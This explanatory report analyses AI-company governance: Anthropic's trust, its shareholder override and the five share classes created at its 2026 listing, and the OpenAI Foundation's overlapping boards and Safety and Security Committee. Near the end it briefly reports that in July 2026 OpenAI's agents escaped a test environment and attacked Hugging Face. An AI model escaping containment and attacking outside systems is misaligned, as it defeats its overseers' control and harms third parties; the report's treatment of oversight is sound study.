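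Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. The consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 and agreed to a separate board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors. These directors could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For about twenty years they settled disputes with Unilever in private. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold Unilever securities. In 2022, against the directors' wishes, Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream indefinitely in Israel and the territories Israel controls.

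Fried and Reiter's other example is OpenAI, whose directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. He returned within days, and most of the directors left. Fried and Reiter conclude that Anthropic's override, which they call a "kill switch", makes a similar collapse much less likely.

The evidence for this is thin. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with overseers of this kind. Two of the three arrangements failed, but three cases are too few to show how often such arrangements fail. Gioino reports that Unilever lost between $20 billion and $26 billion in market value in the months after the announcement, but many things affect the share price of a company that size. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

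Ben & Jerry's is also an awkward comparison because it had only one shareholder, Unilever. If shareholders had been able to dismiss the directors, Unilever could have done so whenever it liked, and the directors would have had no independence. An 85% threshold restrains shareholders only when the votes are spread among many of them with different interests.

The argument that an override can influence trustees even when nobody uses it is more persuasive. Trustees who know that shareholders can remove them will avoid decisions that almost all shareholders would reject. "The guardians have some power", Fried told Gioino, "but they can't go too far". He and Reiter expect shareholders to hold back if humanity is truly in danger, and otherwise to fear public criticism or government intervention. They think a vote is most likely when the trust's directors behave unreasonably and few outsiders would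 object to their removal.

Investors may also refuse to fund a company without such a safeguard. The company would then have to choose between a trust with an override and no trust. Gioino notes that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who left OpenAI to found their own companies, did not adopt overseers of this kind. That fits Fried and Reiter's prediction that few companies will choose overseers whom investors cannot remove, though the two founders may have had other reasons.

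### The case against it

An override gives shareholders the final decision when their interests and the public's diverge, which is when the trust was meant to matter. When shareholders agree with the trustees, the company would probably have acted the same way without a trust. The trust makes a difference only when shareholders object but too few of them will vote to end the trust. Fried and Reiter accept this drawback, writing that the override makes Anthropic's trustees more likely to do too little.

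The two sides disagree most sharply about whether shareholders would recognise a real emergency. A warning about an AI model will rarely come with proof. Suppose the trust's directors want to delay a model for a year because they see a 2% chance of a disaster. Shareholders would bear nearly all the financial loss from the delay, while people everywhere would share the harm if the disaster happened. A shareholder who believes the 2% figure could still prefer to release the model. One who doubts it could sincerely call the directors unreasonable, which is when Fried and Reiter expect a vote. The rule as Morley and colleagues describe it applies in the same way whether the trustees are wrong or their decision merely costs shareholders money.

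Deterrence has the same weakness, because trustees who fear removal may drop a justified objection before they raise it, and nobody outside would learn of it. A long period without a vote could mean that the trustees had behaved sensibly or that they had stopped resisting. Fried's suggestion that ten or fifteen quiet years might lead others to copy the structure would therefore need evidence of what the trustees did in that time.

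These objections are stronger against a broad or easy override than against having one at all. Anthropic's rules could have let shareholders remove an individual trustee for misconduct while the other trustees chose the successor. Or they could have required two votes, held a year apart, to test whether shareholders still objected once a particular release was no longer at stake. The drafters' public account describes a power to change the whole trust, with a high threshold as the main protection against misuse.

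A high threshold also protects bad trustees. If the founders held more than 15% of the votes before the listing, they could have blocked the removal of trustees even if every other shareholder wanted them out. Fried and Reiter expected new share sales, including the public offering, to reduce the founders' percentage and therefore their ability to block. In general shareholder votes, however, the listing increased the founders' power, because their special share now gives them a majority.

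## What power did the 2026 listing give Anthropic's founders and employees over the trust?

Before the listing, Anthropic's seven co-founders could probably block a shareholder vote to overrule the trust, but they needed outside investors to win one. The listing gave the founders a share with just over half of the general shareholder vote and created a separate class of voting stock for other employees. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, they may no longer need outside investors to do so.

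Founder control came late in the listing process. Anthropic published seven drafts of its registration statement. A deal lawyer who compared them in The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) found that the first gave control to the trust and had no founder share. Anthropic added the founders' share in a later draft.

### The five classes of stock

The cover of the October prospectus lists five classes of common stock, and the final November version kept that design. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, adds details about who holds them.

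| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on "certain limited matters" | No |
| F | Founder LLC, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
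| T | The trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes the Class T directors | No |

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic combined every thousand Class T shares into one, which left the trust with a single share. This did not affect the trust's power, because the trust still holds the whole class.

Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. According to Mowshowitz, the fund holds Class N stock so that it will not vote. Otherwise, whoever ran the fund would have a large block of votes that nobody had paid for.

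Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold 100 million Class N shares to pension funds, the number of Class A votes would rise by 100 million. Existing Class A holders would each have a slightly smaller part of the vote, but the founders' 50.1% would not change.

### How one share keeps 50.1% of the vote

The Class F share has no fixed number of votes. Anthropic works out the number for each vote from the votes of all the other shares. If those other votes number V and the Class F share has F votes, then F must be 50.1% of the total:

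F = 0.501 × (F + V), so F = (0.501 ÷ 0.499) × V, or about 1.004 × V.

If the other shares carry 10 billion votes, the Class F share carries about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic then issues 5 billion more Class A shares, the Class F share will carry about 15.06 billion. Anthropic's founders therefore don't lose power when they sell shares or when the company issues many new ones, unlike founders at most founder-controlled companies, where each founder share has a fixed number of votes, often ten.

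The percentage is based on all outstanding voting shares, including those whose owners never vote, so the founders' majority is larger in practice. If only 8 billion of the 10 billion other votes were cast, the Class F share would have almost 56% of the total cast.

The founders also own Class A shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder holds about 3.2% of that class after the offering, or 1.6% of the total vote. Together with the Class F share, this gives the seven founders about 61% of the vote if they all vote the same way. They own much less of the company's value. If 846.8 million shares are about 5% of Anthropic, it has roughly 17 billion shares, and the founders' 1.7 billion are about a tenth of the total.

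Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. If the recipients also got the votes, the founders' own Class A shares would carry about 2% of the total vote instead of about 11%, but the founders would still have the 50.1%. A founder can also give away shares and keep the votes. Dario Amodei has permanent authority to vote 4.6 million shares that belong to charitable funds. Those shares are less than 0.1% of Class A, but the founders could keep more of their own votes if they used such arrangements more widely.

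### How the seven founders decide

Founder LLC has seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. According to a summary of the final prospectus by Libnanews, a Lebanese news site, each has one vote, and a majority normally decides how to use the Class F share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, which is critical of the arrangement, notes that any four members can therefore direct the controlling vote.

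Benjamin Mann is not a member, although he has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that people often call him a co-founder. He presumably counts as an employee and can hold Class E stock.

A founder who loses the vote inside Founder LLC can still vote his or her own Class A shares the other way. This has little effect, since each founder has only 1.6% of the total vote through those shares.

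If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, provided that enough Class A holders vote. For example, if 60% of the Class A votes cast are for a merger and 40% are against, the Class F votes also split 60 to 40. Seven founders can deadlock on a yes-or-no question only if someone abstains or cannot vote, while six could split three against three.

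Under this rule, founders cannot defeat a motion just by refusing to agree, because the Class A holders then decide it. To be sure of defeating it, the opponents need a majority of the founders to vote no. If the same rule applied to a vote on the trust and the founders split three to three, the three who wanted to protect the trustees would have to rely on the public shareholders.

Some decisions need more than a majority of the founders. Libnanews does not say which, but a vote to overrule the trust is likely one of them. Before the listing, one way to override the trust required the agreement of 75% of the founders' shares. If Founder LLC similarly requires 75% of its members to agree, two founders can withhold its support. If a simple majority is enough, four founders can commit the whole Class F share to removing the trustees.

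### Can founders and employees overrule the trust?

Mowshowitz lists this power among his ten main findings from the prospectus. He expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely through the Class F share, and writes that "with the employees they can overrule" the trust. This implies that the founders need the employees' support but not the trustees' consent.

Other evidence fits his reading. Class E stock gives employees no money and no vote on ordinary business, so Anthropic must have created it for a few decisions it considered important. KSL also reports that Anthropic planned for the possibility that the Class T stock would cease to exist. The company's stated aim was to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

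The public evidence for the override is good, but Mowshowitz names the groups without saying how large a vote they need, and Libnanews reports only that the Class T stock has its own conditions for amendment. These accounts also do not establish whether Class A holders vote on the override too.

The governing documents became public on 26 October. According to Rijo, Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founder agreement as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2 to its registration statement, and its charter and bylaw documents as Exhibits 3.1 to 3.5. The current percentages should be in those exhibits. The 75% and 85% thresholds that *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* made public were for the classes of stock that existed before the listing, and may no longer apply.

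Because the trust's separate class vote lets it block an amendment that weakens the Class T share, an override could take two main forms:

- The trust agreement could let shareholders change how trustees are chosen or removed. The Class T share would keep all its powers, but other people would use them.
- The certificate could state in advance that the Class T share ends or converts into ordinary stock after a certain vote. No amendment would be necessary, so the trust would have no amendment to block.

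Before the listing, the override appears to have worked through the trust agreement, but the certificate that took effect at the listing may differ from the earlier one.

### Whose votes would an override need?

The founders' and employees' power over the trust depends on how Anthropic counts the votes. If all classes vote together and the Class F share has its usual 50.1%, no override could pass without that share. If instead Class E stock had no part in the vote and the old 85% threshold still applied, the founders would start with about 61% and need another 24 points, or about three-fifths of the Class A votes they do not own. With a 75% threshold, they would need a little over a third of those votes.

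If employees had enough Class E votes, the founders and employees could reach the threshold together without the investors. Mowshowitz's wording fits such a rule.

It also fits a rule under which founders and employees vote separately and both must approve. Either group could then protect the trust by refusing. The employees' ability to do so would depend on the majority required among them. If Anthropic required three-quarters of the Class E votes, holders of just over a quarter could stop the founders. If it required only half, the founders could get the employees' approval much more easily.

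Under either rule, outside investors could remove the trustees against the founders' wishes only if the trust agreement gave them a separate way to do so, or if the founders were deadlocked and the Class F share followed the Class A vote.

The uncertainty about the threshold matters more for the founders. An override that needs four founders and half of the employee votes is a practical threat to trustees who delay a model, while one that needs six founders and 85% of the employee votes is closer to an emergency power.

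### How employees get their votes

According to Mowshowitz, employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the number of shares they have pledged to charity. An employee who has pledged 500,000 shares would have about 500 times as many votes as one who has pledged 1,000. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, but people who joined early, when the company gave out more shares, could hold most of the votes.

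This design makes sense because a person who has promised shares to charity gains less personally when the share price rises, and so has less reason to remove trustees for costing the company money. Employees also know more about Anthropic's models than almost anyone outside the company, so some of them could judge a claim by the founders that the trustees had misunderstood a safety problem.

The pledge does not remove the financial interest, though, because an employee who gives away half of their shares still owns the other half. The charities also receive more if the price rises. A donor who cares about malaria or animal welfare may want them to receive as much as possible, and could sincerely believe that a delay would lead to deaths.

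Employees also depend on the founders for their jobs. All seven founders work at the company. The Amodeis lead it, and some of the others run research or computing. Employees could fear that voting against the founders would hurt their careers, even without a threat. A secret ballot would help, but employees would still know what their managers wanted.

Rijo reports that employees lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor. This stops a rival's staff from voting on Anthropic's trust, but it also takes the vote from people who leave for another laboratory because they have lost confidence in Anthropic's approach to safety. Rijo mentions only moves to competitors. If employees lost their votes on leaving for any reason, managers could change the electorate by dismissing people.

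### What the founders can do alone

The founders' 50.1% is enough to win any simple-majority shareholder vote that includes all the voting stock. They can therefore choose the three directors outside Class T on their own. They can also block a merger or an amendment to the certificate, since both ordinarily need shareholder approval.

This limits the trust as well as outside investors. If the trust's directors wanted to amend the certificate to give the trustees more power, the founders could block the change. The founders cannot amend it alone either, because the board must first propose any change and most directors belong to Class T.

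The founders might have more freedom to change the bylaws, which shareholders in a Delaware company can ordinarily do without the board. Adding board seats would not let the founders outnumber the trust permanently, because Class T would still have five seats on a board of nine.

A larger board could still give the founders a temporary advantage, because they could fill their new seat at once, while the trustees have taken months or years to fill some of theirs. The old certificate would have allowed an increase from seven seats to nine, with one new seat for each side, without the trust's consent. If the current certificate has the same rule, the trustees' best protection is to have candidates ready.

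Mowshowitz's claim that the founders will largely run Anthropic is stronger than the voting rules alone support. The Class F share elects only three of seven directors and gives no power over most board decisions. But the founders also run the company day to day, and according to the press account of the seventh board seat, a committee they are expected to control can veto who fills it. The trust can overcome those advantages only if its directors act together, and directors who know about the override may hesitate to do so.

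### When founder control ends

The Class F share ends when too few founders remain. The Legal 500 notes that it has no time limit. Some other companies set one so that founder control ends after, for example, ten years.

According to Libnanews's account of the final prospectus, if Founder LLC has fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins. When that period ends, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment. The process takes at least 540 days, or about eighteen months. Lichtenberg mentions only the first 90 days, which makes the end of founder control sound much faster than it is. Other events, including the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end founder control.

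Three founders are enough to keep the share in effect, and two of those three could then direct its votes. They might own very little of the company, since Lichtenberg writes that a founder can give away 98% of their shares and still take part. If the share keeps its votes during the 450 days, a single remaining founder could control half of the general vote for more than a year.

The meaning of "eligible" therefore matters. Mowshowitz writes that the trust will run Anthropic "once enough founders leave". If founders lose their eligibility when they stop working for the company, the board could reduce the number of eligible founders. A board with a majority loyal to the trust could dismiss the chief executive, and a new chief executive could dismiss other founders. Five departures would start the 90-day period. The founders would have plenty of time to try, with the employees' help, to overrule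 the trust before they lost the share. A careful drafter would also have protected founders whom the company dismisses without good reason.

After the Class F share ends, the trust keeps its right to elect the Class T directors. Class A holders elect the other directors and decide general matters. KSL reports that the board will then be split into three groups of similar size, with one group up for election each year for a three-year term. An outsider who bought a majority of the Class A shares would need several years to replace all the directors outside Class T, and still could not elect a majority of the board.

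Such a staggered board could also limit the trust's power to remove directors. Under Delaware's default rule, shareholders can remove directors on a staggered board only for cause. Unless Anthropic's certificate says otherwise, the trustees might have to wait up to three years to replace a director they were unhappy with. Anthropic says the trust can generally remove Class T directors, so the certificate probably contains an exception. That exception would have to remain in force after the board changes.

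Anthropic may keep Nasdaq's exemption for controlled companies after its founders lose control. The Legal 500 links Anthropic's controlled-company status to the timing of the Class F share, but KSL and UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* both attribute it to the trust's right to elect most of the board. If they are right, Anthropic could keep putting managers on its nominating committee after the Class F share ends.

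The Class E stock expires with the Class F share, so both groups in Mowshowitz's coalition lose their special votes at the same time. If the override ends too, trustees who choose their own successors would answer to nobody outside the trust except a court, a situation the 2023 "failsafe" was meant to prevent. If the override passes to Class A holders instead, its strength again depends on the threshold. An 85% requirement would be very hard to meet in a public company, where many small investors never vote.

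### What happens if the trust's share ends first

The founders would gain most if the Class T share ended while they still held the Class F share. Their 50.1% of the vote applies to the election of every director outside Class T. With no Class T directors left, the founders would presumably choose all seven directors, as well as controlling the general vote.

This gives the founders a conflict of interest in any vote to end the Class T share, because they would help decide whether the trust had failed and would take over its seats if they decided it had. Employees would be the main check on the founders, since by Mowshowitz's reading the vote would need employees' support.

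Founders who wanted to attract less attention could leave the Class T share in place and change the trustees. Anthropic could then say truthfully that an independent trust still elected most of its board, and the new trustees might be well qualified. Outsiders would need to look at who had chosen the new trustees and why the old ones had left.

According to KSL, Anthropic says that even if the Class T stock passed to someone not bound by the company's mission, directors would still have to follow the "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose". Directors would keep their legal duty to consider the public, but that duty leaves them so much freedom that it is a poor substitute for a body that can replace them.

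The founders' past conduct counts in their favor. They set up the trust voluntarily and have pledged most of their wealth to charity. People who wanted only money and control would have had little reason to do either. But the rules will apply for decades, and may eventually apply to two or three remaining founders whose views have changed.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic argues that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report based on an early copy of the filing, describes the aim as protecting the company's leaders from market pressure so that they can serve the public good. In the filing, Anthropic also warned investors that this could lead to decisions that hurt its finances and share price.

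Sharing control among seven founders has an advantage over giving it to one person, because Dario Amodei needs at least three other founders to agree before he can direct the Class F share. The Straits Times contrasts Anthropic with SpaceX, whose stock market listing concentrated power in Elon Musk. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed united since. Their unity makes a deadlock unlikely, but it also makes them less likely to restrain one another.

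The Class F share also protects the company from a takeover. Anthropic expects the structure to make an unwanted merger or the removal of directors harder, according to UA.News, which cites a CNBC report. A buyer who acquired every Class A share would have 49.9% of the general vote and could not elect any director without the founders. This protection may matter less for a company that expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion, because very few buyers could afford it. The structure has a more practical effect on ordinary investors who want to change the company's policy.

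Investors who hold Class A shares cannot outvote the founders if the founders agree among themselves. Anthropic says in the filing that Class A holders generally cannot affect an outcome "regardless of how they vote". Protos objects that the public must trust the founders. UA.News reports that Anthropic also warned that the founders' and the trust's interests may differ from those of other shareholders.

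Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on how common founder control has become. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with multiple classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. This does not show that founder control caused the better returns, since founders of unusually promising companies can demand better terms. The data also don't measure whether founders protected the public.

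Shareholders sometimes push a company to take less risk. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. The Straits Times notes that activist shareholders had tried for years to raise such concerns at Meta's annual meetings, where Mark Zuckerberg controls the vote. Anthropic's founders could ignore a similar warning. Anthropic's trust could still respond by choosing different directors, but only if the trustees were willing to risk a conflict with the people who may be able to overrule them. Meta has no body that could respond this way.

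### Does the Cloudflare case matter?

A Delaware dispute over founder control at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has raised doubts about arrangements of this kind. According to The Legal 500, Cloudflare's founders ended up in the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, because they tried to add such control seven years after the company went public. Their plan included giving shareholders new non-voting stock. Founders can reduce their investment without losing control by selling such stock and keeping their voting shares.

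Anthropic's position differs from Cloudflare's because Anthropic created the Class F share before it sold any shares to the public, and described it on the cover of its prospectus. Buyers of Class A stock knew they would have a minority of the votes, while Cloudflare's investors had bought their shares under other terms. The Legal 500 draws the same contrast and advises founders to settle control before a listing.

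The dispute therefore gives people who bought in the offering weak grounds to challenge the Class F share. People who invested before the listing are in a different position because they already owned shares when Anthropic added founder control, but many of them would have had a chance to vote on the new certificate.

The case would become more relevant if Anthropic later changed the terms in the founders' favor, for example by requiring only one founder, instead of three, to keep the Class F share alive. Public shareholders could then argue, as Cloudflare's did, that the founders had taken something from them after they invested. Such a suit would protect the shareholders' votes but would not necessarily help the trustees, because removing them might leave every Class A holder with the same votes as before.

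## Who chooses the directors of the OpenAI Foundation and of the company it controls?

The OpenAI Foundation's directors choose each other and appoint the whole board of the company, OpenAI Group. The foundation has no shareholders who could overrule them, whereas Anthropic's founders and employees can apparently vote to overrule its trust. Since September 2026, nine of the eleven directors have sat on both boards, so the company's directors largely supervise themselves.

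### How the Foundation's directors choose each other

The Foundation's directors choose new directors. Under its bylaws, the directors are the nonprofit's only members, and only members can elect or remove directors, set the number of seats or change the bylaws. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the nonprofit filed with California's charity regulator, includes a copy of the bylaws. The incorporator, Jonathan Levy, appointed the first directors.

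Directors serve one-year terms. More than half of the directors in office make a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid vote, and a majority of those present can elect a director. On a board of eleven, six directors could meet and four of them could elect a new director. Board members can also remove a director at any time, with or without cause, as they did to Altman in November 2023. They need no meeting or advance notice if enough of them sign a written consent, which would presumably take six signatures on a board of eleven.

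The 2017 bylaws allowed at most seven directors and the Foundation now has eleven, so OpenAI has changed the bylaws since then. It may have changed the voting rules too. But in May 2026 Fried and Reiter still treated the directors as appointing themselves and answering to nobody else. They also thought OpenAI's investors had no equivalent of Anthropic's override.

When California and Delaware allowed the restructuring in October 2025, they set conditions on the directors' duties and required some directors to stay off the company's board, but the Foundation decides who those directors are. The states gained no say over individual appointments, so outsiders have no direct way to replace a director. A dissenting director is at greater risk from colleagues because, if the 2017 voting rules still apply, any six of the eleven directors can decline to re-elect the other five at the next annual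 election.

### Who can remove the company's directors?

OpenAI first planned to give the nonprofit much less power over the company. Its December 2024 proposal would have left the nonprofit as a minority shareholder that ran charitable projects. Two months later, the board rejected an unsolicited bid from a group led by Elon Musk. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI reportedly considering special voting rights for nonprofit* (2025), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the directors were then considering special votes for the nonprofit to defend against a takeover. In the final arrangement, the Foundation received the company's Class N stock.

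The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the Foundation "the sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors for as long as it holds that stock. It also gives the Foundation "the power and authority" to remove them, but without the word "sole". Delaware's conditions make the same distinction.

In *Our structure*, OpenAI mentions only the Foundation's power to replace OpenAI Group's directors "at any time". Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and two advocacy groups that had opposed the company's plans, cites OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, which also lets shareholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, or three directors on a board of nine.

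The certificate thus gives investors more power than Delaware's default rule, which would have let only the Foundation remove these directors without cause.

The vote would still be hard to win. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. If each share has one vote and removal requires two-thirds of all shares, a removal that the Foundation opposes needs 66.7 of the other 74 percentage points. Microsoft would have to agree, along with the holders of about five-sixths of the employees' and other investors' shares.

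New share sales make it easier to remove directors because they shrink the Foundation's stake. The Foundation would need more than a third of the votes to block a removal by itself. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculates that if all of this money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to 22.3%. Its opponents could then remove a director even if shareholders with 11% of the votes did not join them, compared with about 7% before. OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner, which would probably reduce the stake again.

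Shareholders who won such a vote would gain little, because only the Foundation can fill the empty seats. Unless the certificate forbids it, the Foundation could reappoint the dismissed directors. A dismissed director who also sat on the Foundation's board would keep that seat and could vote on the replacement.

Even so, Not For Private Gain objects to the rule because shareholders could use it against directors who put the mission ahead of profit. A director who expects such a vote may become more cautious. This threat is weak compared with an override that can remove the overseers themselves, because the rule has a yearly limit and the Foundation chooses the successors.

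### Who sits on which board?

At the restructuring, the Foundation had eight directors: Bret Taylor, Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. All except Kolter, a computer scientist, also joined the company's board. OpenAI promised that, within a year, a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board.

The overlap between the two boards grew after July 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY, would join both. In early September the foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its own board only. Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee, led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He and Kolter can attend the company's board meetings as observers but cannot vote.

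According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Foundation needed at least two directors who were not on the company's board, including the chair of its safety committee. OpenAI had promised to meet this condition by 28 October 2026. Kolter and Christiano satisfy it, so by Delaware's wording OpenAI kept its promise several weeks early.

The California Attorney General's memorandum requires "at least one current NFP director", besides the committee's chair, to serve only on the Foundation's board ("NFP" is the nonprofit). The wording leaves some doubt about whether Christiano's appointment met this condition. If "current" means in office when OpenAI signed, it did not, and one of the seven directors with two seats had to give up the company seat. OpenAI seems to have read it this way in 2025, when it wrote that a second director would "transition"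 to the Foundation's board alone. If "current" means in office at the deadline, Christiano counts.

### How many votes would the Foundation need?

The table assumes that removing a company director takes a majority of all the Foundation's directors.

| Date | Foundation directors | On both boards | Votes needed | Votes needed from directors on both boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
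| July 2026 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| September 2026 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 4 |

The last column shows how many more votes are needed to remove a director if everyone who serves only on the Foundation's board supports removal. In September 2026, Kolter and Christiano could provide two of the six votes, and the other four had to come from people who served on the company's board with the director facing removal. If that director sat on both boards and opposed the motion, its supporters needed four of the other eight directors who sat on both.

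The doubt about California's wording makes little difference. If an existing director had left the company's board and Christiano had not joined, the Foundation would have had ten directors, eight of them on both boards. A majority would still have been six, including at least four who sat on both boards.

Removing one director is therefore possible if the board is seriously divided. Removing the whole company board is much less likely, because at least four directors would have to vote to remove themselves from it. Directors who serve only on the Foundation's board would have a majority if four more of the eleven gave up their company seats.

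The same votes could decide whether Altman keeps his job as chief executive. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and expert witness for Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI, analyzed the company's new bylaws for the trial. According to *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), an article on the e-commerce news site Shopifreaks, the bylaws require a vote of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors to dismiss the chief executive. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough.

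Altman is the only employee on the company's board, so eight directors count towards this threshold. Six must agree to dismiss him, so three can block it. But the Foundation could overcome that block by removing one of the three from the company's board. This takes six votes on the Foundation's board, which the other five would have if Kolter or Christiano joined them. The five would then be more than two-thirds of the seven remaining non-employee directors, enough to dismiss Altman.

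This route works only if the Foundation still decides by simple majority. It also takes two votes instead of one, which gives the chief executive and his supporters time to respond. The new rule therefore makes a sudden dismissal harder, but a determined majority of the Foundation can still dismiss him.

### Why OpenAI put the same people on both boards

OpenAI says the overlap helps the mission and commercial success advance together and avoids "fragmented governance". Two separate boards might disagree about the same decision and leave managers unsure which one to follow. Directors who attend the company's meetings also learn of its plans early, an advantage Anthropic's trustees lack.

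But a Foundation director can get that information without a vote on the company's board. Under the memorandum, Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives the same papers as its directors. The Foundation could have given all its directors observer seats like his. That leaves avoiding disagreement between the two boards as the main reason for the overlap. But disagreement can be useful, because the Foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors matters most when it thinks they are wrong.

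Not For Private Gain argues that the overlap could make this power "effectively meaningless" if directors on both boards are loyal mainly to the company. It adds that even conscientious directors would struggle to keep the two jobs apart. They must serve the mission and the public when acting for the Foundation, but must usually balance the mission against shareholders' interests when acting for the company.

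The two duties nearly coincide on safety and security, where the company's directors may consider only the mission, but they conflict more in other areas. For example, if the company's board approved a lobbying campaign that helped profits but harmed the mission, nine of the eleven people who could replace the board for it would themselves have been on that board.

California tried to reduce the problem by requiring directors who sit on both boards to attend yearly training on their separate duties, but the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it. The California Attorney General also required most of the company's directors to be independent, meaning that they cannot be managers or employees, or have interests that could compromise their judgment. The company's board decides whether a director has such interests.

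That decision is not a formality, because several directors do business with OpenAI or in its market. Not For Private Gain lists six:

- Altman has invested in companies that are OpenAI's partners or suppliers.
- Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
- D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer.
- Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers.
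- Vélez and Vince both run companies that buy OpenAI's products.

All six sit on both boards, and they make up a majority of the Foundation's eleven directors. Their interests are not identical, and a customer might want OpenAI to be more careful. Still, the Foundation could have chosen directors without such ties when it added seats in July 2026.

Not For Private Gain pointed out in 2025 that if the board identified with the company, the Class N stock would mainly protect the directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft. Investors who disliked the company's strategy could not elect a rival board, however many shares they bought. The special votes that Silicon Republic described as a defense against Musk would have had a similar effect.

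The overlap gives Altman no formal way to replace the overseers. He has one vote among eleven on the Foundation's board and one among nine on the company's. He also cannot sit on the company's nominating committee, because the memorandum reserves it for independent directors. Anthropic's president, by contrast, sits on that company's nominating committee.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation's clearest power over particular decisions belongs to its Safety and Security Committee. The committee predates the restructuring, and the states insisted that it stay part of the nonprofit. Its chair must be a Foundation director who does not sit on the company's board, and the California Attorney General's memorandum names Kolter as the first. Christiano joined the committee when he joined the Foundation's board.

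The memorandum does not specify who appoints the committee's members or the next chair. Under Delaware's default rule, a majority vote of the Foundation's board would decide. Unless the Foundation has adopted a different rule, the nine directors who also sit on the company's board have more than enough votes to choose or remove the committee members who review the company's safety decisions.

If those nine made one of themselves chair of the committee, that person would have to leave the company's board. They could instead choose Christiano, or elect a new director who sits only on the Foundation's board and make that person chair. Other committee members may sit on both boards. The memorandum requires notice to California of any material change to the committee's authority, but not of a change in its members. Delaware gets advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance",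 which might or might not include replacing the chair.

The committee has broad authority on paper. It reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys its models, and it can demand safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow a model's release. The memorandum also required the company and the Foundation to sign a contract giving the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.

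The exact limits are harder to establish. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI has not revealed the terms of that contract or how it defines "safety and security". OpenAI also has not published the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. The memorandum explicitly lets the committee stop a release but does not mention stopping a training run or an internal test.

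The omission matters because a model can cause harm before its release. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The committee's power to review development might have allowed it to demand better safeguards for such tests. Not For Private Gain could not tell whether OpenAI had informed the committee of earlier warning signs. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation.

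The best evidence that the committee uses its authority is Kolter's testimony at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more information had caused delays on other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. This shows that the committee can slow a release when the company cooperates, but not what would happen if it wanted to stop a valuable model for months and the company's directors disagreed.

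Such a dispute would require people who can examine the company's technical claims. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff. By September 2026 the Foundation had hired people to manage its grants but had not appointed a chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

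The memorandum gives the Foundation a contractual right to more help. The company must provide, without charge, the staff, research access and other services that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. If the committee wanted to use the company's resources to scrutinize the company more closely, it would therefore have to persuade at least four directors who also sit on the company's board to demand them.

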